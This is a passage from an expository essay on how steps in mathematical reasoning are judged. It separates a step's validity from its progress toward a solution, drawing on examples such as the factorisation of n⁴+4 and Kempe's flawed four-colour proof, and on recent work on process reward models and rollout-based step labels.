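In this formula, q is the question, a is the correct answer and t is the step. One model, g, learns to predict the answer from the question and the step, and the other, g′, from the question alone. If they give the correct answer probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, the step adds about 0.87 bits. A step that raises the probability from 1% to 2% adds a whole bit, although the gain is only one percentage point, so this measure and the advantage can rank steps differently on very hard problems. The formula requires the correct answer, so nobody can compute it for an open problem.

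What counts as information depends on the observer, much as progress does. In Claude Shannon's standard theory, processing a message never adds information about its source. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, count only the information that an observer with limited computing power can use, and under their definition computation can create information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of decryption, which increases the usable information in a text. For an observer that could compute any function, however, the measure reduces to Shannon's. Similarly, a valid deduction spells out what the premises already contained, so it informs only those who had not yet worked it out.

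A failed attempt can be progress on one definition and a setback on another. Suppose exactly one of four approaches works, each is equally likely to be the right one, and a solver has time to try two. Her chance of success is 50%. She tries one and it fails. She now knows more, because only three candidates remain, but she has time to try only one of them, so her chance drops to 33%. A colleague who reads her notes and has time for two tries starts at 67% instead of 50%.

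Farmer's paper may have saved other mathematicians time on Jensen polynomials. But he argued that the route was unpromising, not that it can't work. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that these polynomials have only real zeros, so a proof of either would prove the other. Not everybody gave up on the route. *An asymptotic Jensen-Polya criterion for GRH* (2026) takes up the polynomials that involve no differentiation, with an AI system carrying out the detailed calculations.

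### Looking back and looking ahead

Pólya's well-known guide to problem solving separates judgements of progress from judgements of validity. In UCLA's summary, *George Polya's tips for problem solving*, a solver looking for a plan asks whether she could change the unknown or the data so that they are "nearer to each other". When she carries out the plan, she checks that each step is correct.

Checking a step's validity means examining its grounds, all of which exist by the time the solver writes it. Whether the step brings her nearer depends on a solution that she hasn't found and that may not exist, and the answer can change as she learns. When the student with the x⁴ equation discovers that she can try small whole numbers, the expansion becomes a much better step for her than it was the week before, though its validity hasn't changed.

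The Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. According to Techno-Science, Alpöge himself does not yet understand all of its arguments, and researchers are trying to turn the code into explanations that specialists can follow. Until they do, it will be hard to say, even with a complete proof, which earlier theorems, bounds and equivalent statements had brought anyone nearer to it.

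## Correct but useless, flawed but promising

A problem that a strong school student can solve makes it easier to see validity and progress come apart. Show that n⁴ + 4 is composite, meaning that it has a factor other than 1 and itself, for every integer n greater than 1. The solution depends on noticing that n⁴ + 4 is only 4n² short of the square of n² + 2:

$$n^4 + 4 = (n^2 + 2)^2 - (2n)^2 = (n^2 - 2n + 2)(n^2 + 2n + 2)$$

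The smaller factor equals (n − 1)² + 1, which is at least 2 when n is greater than 1, so n⁴ + 4 is composite. This check is needed because at n = 1 the factor is 1, and 1⁴ + 4 = 5 is prime.

Here are five steps that a solver might write before she has the solution.

| Step | Valid? | Nearer to a solution? |
|---|---|---|
| n⁴ + 4 is greater than n⁴ | Yes | No |
| n⁴ + 4 = (n² + 2)² − (2n)² | Yes | Yes, the rest is routine |
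| n⁴ + 4 = (n² + 2)² − 2n² | No | Yes, if she notices the slip |
| n⁴ + 4 is greater than 4, so it is composite | No | No |
| 2 divides n⁴ + 4 if n is even, and 5 divides it if n is not a multiple of 5 | Yes | Hard to say |

The line "n⁴ + 4 is greater than n⁴" is true but useless for proving that n⁴ + 4 is composite, since the same is true of n⁴ + 1, which is prime when n = 2. An attempt at an open problem can consist entirely of such lines, with no errors and no progress. Lee and Hockenmaier separate redundant steps, which a reader could delete without affecting the reasoning, from irrelevant ones, which have nothing to do with the question. This line is redundant, but only a reader with the finished proof can be sure of that. It would be useful in a proof that n⁴ + 4 is not a square for n > 1. The next square after n⁴ is n⁴ + 2n² + 1, so n⁴ + 4 lies between two neighbouring squares. Some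 graders treat useless steps as mistakes. In *Omni-MATH* (2024), a set of olympiad-level problems, GPT-4o classified the steps of model-generated solutions, and the categories included "unrelated" steps alongside calculation errors.

The solver who subtracts 2n² has made a slip, since the square of n² + 2 is n⁴ + 4n² + 4. Her idea solves the problem once she changes one coefficient. But if she doesn't notice the slip, she can't factor the difference as she hoped, because 2n² is not the square of a whole number, and she may decide that completing the square was a bad idea. She can find the slip without knowing the solution by trying n = 1, which makes the left side 5 and the right side 7.

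### Settling 90% of the cases

If n is even, so is n⁴ + 4. If n is not a multiple of 5, then n⁴ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 5, so 5 divides n⁴ + 4. For n ≥ 2, n⁴ + 4 is at least 20, so either divisor makes it composite. In two lines, the solver has settled 90% of the integers, leaving only the odd multiples of 5, such as 5, 15 and 25.

She might now try more primes. With 13 added, the list settles about 93% of integers. Adding 17 raises this to about 95%, and using all the primes below 100 raises it to about 97%. But no finite list settles every n. The proof uses the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that if we choose one remainder for each of several different primes, infinitely many integers leave exactly those remainders.

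1. Take any finite list of primes, and add 2 if it is missing.
2. By the theorem, infinitely many integers n leave a remainder of 1 on division by 2 and a remainder of 0 on division by every odd prime on the list.
3. For any such n, n⁴ + 4 is odd, so 2 does not divide it.
4. Each odd prime on the list divides n⁴ but not 4, so it does not divide n⁴ + 4.
5. So no prime on the list divides n⁴ + 4.

For the list 2, 3, 5 and 7, one such integer is 105. The smallest prime factor of 105⁴ + 4 = 121,550,629 is 17, which is not on the list.

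The theorem also gives the exact share of integers that a list L leaves unsettled, because remainders on division by different primes are independent of one another:

$$\text{share left} = \prod_{p \in L}\left(1 - \frac{r(p)}{p}\right)$$

Here r(p) is the number of remainders modulo p for which p divides n⁴ + 4. For the primes 2 and 5, the share of integers left unsettled is (1 − 1/2)(1 − 4/5) = 1/10. Adding enough primes brings this share as close to zero as the solver likes, but it never reaches zero, because every prime leaves some integers unsettled.

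This makes "share of cases covered" a poor measure of progress. The solver can push the share towards 100% with a method that will never finish. The correct factorisation takes it from 0% to 100% in one line, and the factorisation with the wrong coefficient scores 0%, although it is much closer to a proof than any list of primes. The share can also be high when the claim is false. If the problem had been to show that n⁴ + 34 is composite for every n greater than 1, divisibility by 2 and 5 would settle the same 90% of integers, but 5⁴ + 34 = 659 is prime.

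Even so, the step may help. The first few unsettled cases are 629 = 17 × 37, 50,629 = 197 × 257 and 390,629 = 577 × 677. Each is a product of two primes, so it splits in only one way, and every factor is one more than a square. For n = 5 the factors are 4² + 1 and 6² + 1, and for n = 15 they are 14² + 1 and 16² + 1. A solver who spots this pattern has found the factorisation. So whether divisibility by 2 and 5 was progress depends on whether she next tries 13 or examines the remaining cases.

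Counting cases makes more sense when the list is finite, but most of the difficulty can still lie in the last few cases. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, describes how Haken reduced the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about spheres in four-dimensional space, to 200 cases. He solved 198 of them but never solved the other two. Grigori Perelman later proved the conjecture by a different method. Haken did better with another problem, on which someone else had left a single case unfinished.

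### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie conjectured that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border always differ. Augustus De Morgan soon proved that five countries cannot all border one another. According to Appel and Haken, who proved the four-colour conjecture in 1976, many amateurs have rediscovered De Morgan's result and thought they had settled the question. But a map can need more colours than it has mutually neighbouring countries. If a ring of five countries surrounds a sixth, the map needs four colours, although no four of the six all border one another.

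In 1879 Alfred Kempe published what seemed to be a proof that four colours are enough for any map. He supposed that some maps need five colours and took one with as few countries as possible. He proved that it must have a country with at most five neighbours. Without that country the map had fewer countries, so four colours were enough. The difficulty was to put the country back without using a fifth colour.

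If the missing country's neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free. Suppose instead that it has four neighbours, coloured red, yellow, green and blue in order. Kempe gave a correct argument for this case. He followed the chain of red and green countries that starts from the red neighbour. If the chain does not reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the missing country. Otherwise, the chain and the missing country form a loop that separates the yellow neighbour from the blue one, so swapping yellow and blue along the chain that starts from the yellow neighbour frees yellow.

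With five neighbours, the difficult case is when their colours, in order, are blue, red, yellow, green, red. Suppose a chain of blue and yellow countries joins the blue and yellow neighbours, and a chain of blue and green countries joins the blue and green neighbours. The blue-yellow chain separates the first red neighbour from the green one, so Kempe could turn that red neighbour green. The blue-green chain separates the second red neighbour from the yellow one, so he could turn that red neighbour yellow. Kempe made both swaps to free red.

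Either swap is valid on its own. But the two fences can cross at a blue country, and then one swap can recolour part of the fence that the other swap relies on. If Kempe makes both swaps, a yellow country and a green country that border each other can both turn red.

Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, was the first to publish this objection, in 1890, eleven years after Kempe's proof. He called the aim of his paper "rather destructive than constructive", as MacTutor's *The four colour theorem* records. Kempe reported the error to the London Mathematical Society and said he could not correct it. In *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?*, Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues (2009) turned Kempe's argument into a computer procedure and note that it sometimes produces a proper four-colouring, so trying it on a few maps might not have exposed the flaw.

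Heawood also used what was left of the argument to prove that five colours are always enough. *The Four-Colour Theorem*, a set of course notes from East Tennessee State University, explains that this works because a single swap is enough when a fifth colour is available.

The 1976 proof follows the same plan as Kempe's proof. He listed four arrangements (a country with two, three, four or five neighbours), at least one of which must appear in the smallest map that needs five colours, if such a map exists. He tried to show that none of them could appear there, and succeeded with the first three. Appel and Haken kept those three, replaced the five-neighbour case with 1,482 larger arrangements, and checked these using 1,200 hours of computer time.

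Mathematicians also use Kempe's swaps to check these arrangements. Wilson gives an early example from a 1913 paper by George Birkhoff. Four countries, each with five neighbours, form a diamond surrounded by six other countries. Of the 31 essentially different ways to colour the six, 16 extend directly to the diamond and the other 15 extend after suitable swaps. The diamond therefore cannot appear in the smallest map that needs five colours. Appel and Haken describe their methods as basically extensions of the valid parts of Kempe's proof.

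Counting cases would have been misleading here too, because Kempe had settled three of his four and the last took until 1976. For much of that time, mathematicians measured progress by the size of map for which four colours were known to be enough. MacTutor gives the figure as 25 countries in 1922, 35 in 1940 and 95 in 1976. Appel and Haken note that up to 1950, people used their results about particular arrangements mainly to raise this number, and that the arrangements they had ruled out were far from a complete list.

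### When a flaw can be repaired

A flaw is repairable if a true statement can replace the wrong line and still lead to the conclusion. This can sometimes be checked before anyone has solved the problem. The solver who subtracted 2n² can check her flaw by expanding a bracket. Suppose another solver claims that n⁴ + 4 is always divisible by 2 or 5. This fails at n = 5, and the Chinese remainder theorem shows that no finite list of primes would work either.

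The flaw in Kempe's proof was harder to judge. He needed to show that the smallest map requiring five colours has no country with five neighbours. This is true, because no map requires five colours, but he had no valid argument for it, and nobody could tell how much work it would take to find one.

Heawood had some evidence in 1890 that Kempe's argument was promising. Three of its four cases were correct, and it had just yielded the five-colour theorem. He still thought the error did not look easy to repair, and he worked on map colouring for nearly 60 years without repairing it. His verdict was reasonable for anyone who had to work by hand. The largest arrangements in the final proof are surrounded by a ring of 14 countries, which has 199,291 essentially different colourings. Wilson reports Appel and Haken's estimate that a person would need about five years of 40-hour weeks to check the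 computer's output for one of the harder arrangements. If progress is relative to a solver, Kempe's unfinished proof was little progress for Heawood and much more for a team with a large computer.

People called the approach promising before it worked. In the late 1940s the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch said in lectures that he believed a suitable list existed, with perhaps ten thousand arrangements. He later learned to judge by eye whether an arrangement could be ruled out, and was right at least 80% of the time.

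Appel and Haken were more systematic. When they began in 1972, they doubted that they could find a proof before much more powerful computers arrived, so they first tried to estimate how long the list of arrangements would be. Heesch had noticed three features that never appeared in any arrangement that had been ruled out. Nobody had proved that arrangements with these features couldn't be ruled out, but Appel and Haken avoided them anyway, and postponed the checks that needed the most computation. They tried their method on a restricted class of maps and needed only 47 arrangements. They guessed that the full problem might be 50 times worse, which they later called a bit optimistic, and carried on. By the summer of 1975, about a year before they finished, they believed that they had a good chance.

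We can judge a step promising before we know the outcome, based on trial runs and on how similar cases have turned out, but that judgement can be wrong. In September 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed a computer centre at Brookhaven in New York, found that the four colour theorem would follow if one arrangement, the "horseshoe", passed a standard test. Heesch recognised it as one he had already listed as passing. Rumours of a proof spread, but Shimamoto asked for a recheck, and after 26 hours of computing the horseshoe failed. Shimamoto had needed only one case to pass, while Appel and Haken still had more than a thousand to check a year later.

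Kempe's proof is also an unusual example, because people remember it for what others made of it. Appel and Haken mention several shorter announced proofs of the theorem, none of which had survived expert scrutiny. Some of them may contain an idea as good as Kempe's, but nobody has done trial runs to find out.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Suppose the solver completes the square but forgets to subtract 4n², and writes n⁴ + 4 = (n² + 2)². The square of a whole number greater than 1 is composite, so she concludes, correctly, that n⁴ + 4 is composite. A grader who checks only her conclusion will give her full marks.

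Zheng and colleagues reported in December 2024 how often solutions with the right final answer contain errors in reasoning. They had language models solve problems from four existing collections, kept a fixed number of right-answer solutions from each collection, and asked experts to check the reasoning. The highest of the four error rates was 51.8%, for olympiad-level problems, which is the figure Lee and Hockenmaier cite.

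| Problems | Solutions with the right answer | Of these, with an error in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
| MATH (competitions) | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

These rates don't measure how often flawed solutions end in the right answer. The data can't be used to calculate that, because the researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers in advance.

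The 51.8% also comes from Omni-MATH solutions written by eight open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The researchers balanced the sample so that neither the weakest nor the strongest models dominated. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so the rate for current models may be quite different.

The experts found the work difficult even though they had reference solutions. Each solution went to three of them, and to as many as five if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed, and they suspect that some of these were for the hardest problems. Among the Omni-MATH solutions kept and labelled as flawed, the first three experts agreed on the location of the first error only 47.8% of the time.

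The most important gap is that the experts did not have to record what kind of error they had found, and a missing justification counted as an error. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the figure while discussing "shortcut reasoning", in which a model guesses the answer from the question and writes an invalid argument for it. Some of the 259 flawed solutions may be like that and others may contain a sound idea and a slip, but the published labels don't show how many there are of each. The difference matters to anyone building on a flawed solution. The solver who wrote (n² + 2)² only has to subtract 4n², whereas a solver who wrote "n⁴ + 4 is greater than 4, so it is composite" reached the same correct conclusion through an argument with nothing worth repairing.

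## How step labels came to mix validity with progress

A process reward model learns to predict its training labels. If the labels record validity, the model should give a low score to the false identity n⁴ + 4 = (n² + 2)². If they record progress, it might give that line a high score, since subtracting 4n² from the right side turns it into the solution. Researchers have used both kinds of label and have often called both "correctness". The confusion grew when they stopped paying people to mark steps and began labeling them by counting successful rollouts.

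### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues had readers check solutions for wrong steps, so the readers' marks concern validity. The researchers call the resulting measure trace error and keep it separate from final-answer error. They recommend feedback on steps when outcomes can't be checked reliably and completely, or when users need to trust the reasoning as well as the answer.

Lightman and colleagues had labellers judge progress as well as validity, marking each step positive, negative or neutral. The main text of their paper describes neutral as a label for ambiguous steps, including "a poor suggestion that is technically still valid". The more specific labelling instructions, in an appendix, require a positive step to meet the standard for neutral and also make progress towards the solution. By that rule, "n⁴ + 4 is greater than n⁴" is neutral and the correct factorisation of n⁴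 + 4 is positive.

These labels therefore reflect both validity and progress. Validity mostly separates negative steps from neutral ones, although a labeller could also mark a step negative for being unreasonable, and progress separates neutral steps from positive ones. But the reward model predicts only whether a step is correct, so neutral steps have to count as either positive or negative, and Lightman and colleagues point out that either is possible at test time. Counting them as positive makes the score mostly a measure of validity, while counting them as negative scores a valid step that leads nowhere like a mistake.

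The answer key also affected which solutions labellers saw. They mostly received solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. This made good use of expensive labour, which eventually covered 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Progress may also be harder for graders to agree on. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers systems that answer questions by searching documents, and includes an audit of the labels a language model gave to each step. The audit measured agreement with κ, which is 0 if two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. κ was 0.82 for steps that give an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the grader had to judge whether the step added "new useful information". The human part of the audit covered only 50 attempts, and κ can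 be low simply because nearly all the labels are the same, so the last figure is weak evidence by itself.

### Labels from rollouts

In 2024 Peiyi Wang and colleagues introduced Math-Shepherd, a way to label steps without people. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe their own version of the procedure:

1. Take a problem with a known final answer and a language model's solution to it, and cut the solution into steps.
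2. From the end of each step, have a policy finish the solution eight times.
3. Compare each of the eight final answers with the known one.
4. For a soft label, record the share that match. For a hard label, call the step correct if at least one matches, and incorrect otherwise.

A soft label estimates the value of the partial solution under that policy. A hard label records whether the policy reached the correct answer at least once in eight tries. Neither involves checking whether the step follows from what came before it.

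The student solving (x² + 3x)² − 2(x² + 3x) − 8 = 0 illustrates the problem. A hard label calls her latest step correct if at least one of eight attempts to finish from there succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability V, the step is labeled correct with probability 1 − (1 − V)⁸.

Suppose that after substituting u for x² + 3x, she factors u² − 2u − 8 as (u − 4)(u − 2) instead of (u − 4)(u + 2), but still reaches the right answer a quarter of the time.

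| Step | Valid? | Chance of finishing | Chance of the hard label "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute u for x² + 3x | Yes | 55% | 99.8% |
| Restate the problem | Yes | 30% | 94% |
| Multiply everything out | Yes | 10% | 57% |
| Write (u − 4)(u − 2) | No | 25% | 90% |

Multiplying out is valid, but she has never solved an equation with x⁴ in it, so in 43% of cases all eight attempts fail and the step gets a bad label. The false factorisation usually gets a good label, because sometimes she multiplies the brackets out, notices the slip and corrects it, and sometimes she makes a second slip and reads off u = 4 or u = −2, which happens to be right. Soft labels are no better here, since on average the false factorisation gets a higher one than the valid expansion.

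A better policy would reduce one error but increase the other. A stronger student would solve the x⁴ equation more often, so the expansion would be labelled good, but she would also recover from the false factorisation more often. Rollouts from a perfect solver that could ignore earlier lines would give every step a good label, and rollouts that never succeed would give every step a bad one.

Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more than one success before calling a step correct. As they raised the threshold, the resulting reward models did worse on both tasks they measured, so they recommend accepting a single success. This makes it less likely that a valid step is labeled incorrect because the rest of the problem is hard, but it also labels more flawed steps correct.

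### The Qwen team's comparison of label sources

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, began by training reward models in the usual way, on rollout labels for solutions to about 500,000 problems. The results disappointed them, and they then compared rollouts with other sources of labels. They distinguish a process reward model, which judges whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer later. Training on rollout labels turns a process reward model into a value model.

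They compared four sets of training data. The public Math-Shepherd data and a larger set of their own both used rollouts. For the third set, a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reviewed the solutions from their own rollout set step by step. It was instructed to check whether each paragraph was logically and mathematically valid and to stop at the first error, and it was not given the answer. The fourth was PRM800K, the human labels from Lightman and colleagues.

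They then gave the reward models two tasks. In one, a small Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven test sets, and the reward model picked one. The score is the share of picks with the right final answer. In the other, *ProcessBench*, the reward model had to find the first error in a solution or report that there was none. Its score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on error-free ones, so a model that calls everything correct scores 0. As the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) shows, most benchmarks for process reward models in mathematics have this same format, so they test validity even when the training labels measured value.

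| Source of labels | Training samples | Right answers when choosing among 8 | F1 for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (the Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The paper's text says that human labels did worst at choosing solutions, but its table shows that the Math-Shepherd data did worse. More importantly, the four datasets are within 1.6 points of one another on this task, and all of them do worse than picking the most common of the eight answers, which gets 66.2%. At finding errors, they differ by almost 28 points, and the smallest dataset does best.

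The two middle rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same solutions and differ only in the labels. The judge's labels score 6.4 points higher at finding errors and 0.6 points lower at choosing. The human labels cover different problems and solutions, so some of their larger lead may have other causes.

Results on the two tasks differ because the choosing task is scored by final answers, as rollouts are. A reward model that picks a flawed solution with the right answer gets full credit. Zhang and colleagues tested how often reward models miss such flaws, using the 521 solutions in *ProcessBench* that contain an error but reach the right answer. On the 259 from Omni-MATH, the model trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in 1.2%, and the model trained on human labels found it in 28.2%.

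Models also seem to learn the opposite mistake, rejecting valid steps, from their labels. The model trained on the Qwen team's rollouts passed 91.2% of the error-free GSM8K solutions but only 54.4% of those from Omni-MATH. Omni-MATH problems are much harder, so rollouts from a valid step presumably fail more often. The model trained on human labels passed 95.3% and 86.3%. But the Math-Shepherd model passed 95.0% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions while finding only 4.0% of the errors, so rollout labels are not always wrong in the same direction. On GSM8K, the Qwen team's rollout labels gave the best F1 of all four sources. Policies rarely fail on easy problems unless they have made a mistake, so a rollout label is probably close to a validity label on those problems.

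To fix this, the team kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge located the first error at the same step. About 40% of the data remained, and training on it gave roughly the same F1 as training on all the judge's labels. They released two models trained on data filtered this way, with F1 scores of 73.5 and 78.3. The larger model scored 69.3% at choosing solutions. An outcome reward model of the same size, which learns to score whole solutions, scored 68.9% at choosing solutions but only 38.9 at finding errors. So a reward model can choose solutions almost as well while being much worse at finding their errors.

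The right way to combine step scores also depends on what they measure. Suppose the partial solutions in a five-step solution have values of 0.3, 0.3, 0.55, 0.8 and 1. Multiplying them gives 0.04, though the solver has certainly finished, so the last score is the sensible one to use. If the same numbers were chances that each step is correct, multiplying would make sense, and the solution would almost certainly contain an error. Zhang and colleagues report that the last score works better for models trained on rollouts, while the product or the minimum works better for the others. The results in their appendix are less clear, because the last score never gave the best average among three public models trained by Math-Shepherd's rollout method.

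Zhang and colleagues concede that value may guide search better than correctness, because the step most likely to be correct may not lead to the answer. They leave combining the two scores to future work.

### Two scores instead of one

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, built such a combination, BiRM, two months later. They took the idea from A*, a route-finding algorithm that adds the length of the route so far to an estimate of the distance remaining. One of their examples asks for p(0) + p(4), where p is a polynomial of degree 4 that begins with x⁴ and has 1, 2 and 3 among its roots. A solver might start with p(x) = x⁴ + ax³ + bx² + cx + d, or with p(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − r). Both are valid, so a validity score cannot separate them, but the second quickly gives p(0) = 6r and p(4) = 24 − 6r, which add up to 24.

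BiRM has two outputs. One predicts whether each step is correct, using labels from a language model, DeepSeek-V3, that judged sampled solutions step by step. The other predicts the chance of reaching the right answer, using labels from eight rollouts per step. When it ranks partial solutions, the system combines the two:

$$f(s_t) = g(s_t) + \beta\, h(s_t)$$

where g combines the correctness scores of the steps up to step t, h is the predicted chance of success, and β sets the weight of h.

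Chen and colleagues compared BiRM with a model trained only on the correctness labels. When choosing among 128 to 512 solutions, BiRM was ahead by 1.1, 2.0 and 2.6 points on average for three base models. In beam search with one base model, it reached 46.1% accuracy on 500 competition problems, against 42.3% for the correctness model and 41.1% for an outcome reward model. These tests count correct final answers, so they show that estimating future success helps a system reach answers, but they don't show that BiRM is better at judging validity.

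A separate test of validity used PRMBench, a benchmark of solutions with planted errors. The correctness model was better at detecting errors early in a solution, the value model was better later on, and BiRM beat both throughout. One explanation is that the policy has enough time to recover from an early error, so its chance of success barely falls, while an error near the end usually ruins the answer.

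The two teams also got opposite results on hard and soft labels. Zhang and colleagues found that hard labels worked better for a model meant to judge correctness, once they had filtered the data. Chen and colleagues found that soft labels worked better for the part of BiRM that predicts success, by 0.6 points on the same 500 problems when choosing among 512 candidates. These results would fit the idea that the labels suit different tasks, though the second difference is too small to prove much.

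BiRM learns to score correctness and future success separately, but adds the two scores when it ranks partial solutions. With equal weights (β = 1), a valid but aimless attempt (0.9 for correctness, 0.2 for future success) ties with a flawed but promising one (0.2 and 0.9). Telling them apart requires looking at the separate scores.

### Newer work that says which notion it means

In 2026 some researchers began to say whether they meant validity or progress. Gadetsky and colleagues note that other work sometimes defines process reward models as value functions, and state that theirs predicts whether each step is correct. They train it using only the probabilities that a language model assigns to the labels "correct" and "incorrect" after each step, without rollouts or an answer key.

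Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, make the opposite choice by defining a step's score as its value, the probability that the final answer is correct given the problem and the steps so far. They also treat rollout counts as noisy. If the true chance of success is 50%, 16 rollouts will give fewer than 6 successes or more than 10 about a fifth of the time. A standard reward model is trained on the observed share of successes as if it were exact. Their model predicts a distribution over the chance of success and is trained to make the observed count likely under that distribution.

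Li and colleagues tested their model on sets of mathematics problems that mostly involve images. Choosing among 16 solutions, it beat a standard reward model by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the base model. They report that it found errors about as well as the standard model. Their paper still contains the old ambiguity, though, because its introduction describes current reward scores as estimates of whether a step is correct.

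*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which studies models that write tests to expose software bugs, comes closer to measuring progress. Its labels depend on how a step's rollout score compares with the score of the partial solution before it. For the first step, or when the earlier score is zero, this comparison isn't possible, so the label is positive if the new score is at least 0.5. To check the trained reward model, the researchers corrected the labels of 150 examples by hand, judging each step in the context of the reasoning. These human judgments may not assess the same thing as the rollout comparison.

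### "Useful" steps in SCOPE-RL

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, use a language model to label progress directly. It sorts steps into five classes:

- *Reversion* steps abandon or doubt reasoning that was correct.
- *Error* steps contain a mistake that the solver does not correct.
- *Redundant* steps restate something already established.
- *Mechanical* steps are correct and new, but only carry out a calculation.
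- *Useful* steps are everything else, such as choosing a strategy or splitting the problem into cases.

Liu and colleagues' prompt for evaluating models applies the classes in this order, so a step with a mistake can never be labeled useful. A grader following it would label n⁴ + 4 = (n² + 2)² − 2n² an error, although the proof only needs the coefficient of n² in the last term changed from 2 to 4.

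During training, the labels affect the reward only if the final answer is right. Every other solution gets zero. If the answer is right, the reward is

$$Q = S_u \cdot \prod_k (1 - \lambda_k r_k) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + 0.5 \ln(N + 1)}$$

where S_u is the share of useful steps, N is the number of steps, and r_k is the share in each of the other classes. The penalty λ_k is 0.05 for mechanical steps, 0.20 for redundant ones, 0.25 for reversions and 0.40 for errors. Suppose that a solution has ten steps, of which six are useful, two mechanical, one redundant and one an error. The useful share is 0.6, the penalties multiply it by 0.93 and the length term by 0.45, so the reward is about 0.25. If the same solution ended with a sign error in the answer, its reward would be 0, however good the six useful steps were.

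Liu and colleagues do reward partial progress in an earlier stage of training. A language model that has the answer splits a hard problem into sub-questions and writes an answer to each. The policy sees only the sub-questions, and earns credit for each one it answers correctly until its first mistake. With four sub-questions, two right answers followed by a wrong one earn 0.25 out of 1. This reward measures progress along one route, which somebody has to know beforehand.

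Most of the gain in accuracy came from the sub-questions. On one training set, average accuracy rose from 55.8% with outcome rewards to 65.9% after the first stage. The reward for useful steps added only 0.5 points, though it made solutions about 16% shorter. On another training set, it added 2.4 points.

Liu and colleagues also labelled the solutions of five Qwen3.5 models of increasing size, using another judge that knew the right answers. Between the third and fifth models, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 84.2% and the share of errors fell from 0.7% to 0.3%, but the share of useful steps stayed at about 64%. Beyond a certain ability, then, the share of steps that a judge calls useful is a poor indicator of how often a model succeeds.

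### What each score measures

| Score or label | What it measures | What the labelling relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Step marks in Uesato and colleagues | Validity | Readers with a reference solution |
| Negative against neutral in Lightman and colleagues | Mostly validity | Labellers with the final answer |
| Neutral against positive in Lightman and colleagues | Progress, as a person judges it | Labellers with the final answer |
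| Soft rollout labels, and the scores of Li and colleagues | Value under one policy | Rollouts and a known answer |
| Hard rollout labels | Whether one policy succeeds at least once | Rollouts and a known answer |
| Models released by Zhang and colleagues | Mostly validity | Rollouts with a known answer, and a judge without one |
| The two scores in Chen and colleagues | Validity and value, separately | A judge for one, rollouts and a known answer for the other |
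| Scores of Gadetsky and colleagues | Validity | A language model's probabilities |
| Labels in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* | Change in value, with exceptions | Rollouts and a check on the finished test |
| "Useful" in Liu and colleagues | Contribution to a solution, as a model judges it | A judge and a known answer |

Most automated scores that people describe as measuring progress actually measure value. To get a step's advantage, a grader still has to subtract the value just before the step, under the same policy or a second one chosen for the purpose.

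## Progress measured by the success rate of a separate prover

In 2024, Setlur and colleagues proposed rewarding each step of the base policy by its advantage under a second policy, which they call the prover and which writes ordinary solutions rather than formal proofs. A model that learns to predict this reward is called a process advantage verifier.

Setlur and colleagues contrast this with the idea, which they trace to Uesato, Lightman and their colleagues, that a step reward should mainly judge correctness. They instead call a step reward good if it helps the base policy get more final answers right.

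### Value and advantage in beam search

In their example, a beam search goes wrong because it ranks on value alone. The search has two partial solutions, A and B, and can keep only two of the six partial solutions that come next. The base policy has a 60% chance of finishing from A and a 30% chance from B.

| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Advantage | Chance after + half the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
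| A1 | 60% | 55% | −5 | 52.5 |
| A2 | 60% | 50% | −10 | 45 |
| A3 | 60% | 70% | +10 | 75 |
| B1 | 30% | 50% | +20 | 60 |
| B2 | 30% | 35% | +5 | 37.5 |
| B3 | 30% | 25% | −5 | 22.5 |

Ranking by value keeps A3 and A1. Ranking by the last column keeps A3 and B1, and so does any weight above 0.2 on the advantage.

B1 is not obviously the better choice. If the base policy made one independent attempt from each partial solution that the system kept, it would solve the problem 86.5% of the time from A3 and A1, and 85% of the time from A3 and B1. The argument for B1 is that it adds variety. Attempts that share A's earlier lines will tend to fail together if one of those lines is a dead end, and every later step in the search builds on the partial solutions that survive now. Setlur and colleagues therefore argue that a search should explore most at the start.

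### The combined reward

They keep the base policy's value and add the prover's advantage to it:

$$r(s, a) = Q_\pi(s, a) + \alpha\, A_\mu(s, a)$$

Here π is the base policy, μ is the prover, Q is the value just after step a, and α sets the weight of the prover's advantage. In a search, the system ranks partial solutions by r. In reinforcement learning, r replaces the usual reward in the policy gradient, the rule for adjusting the policy:

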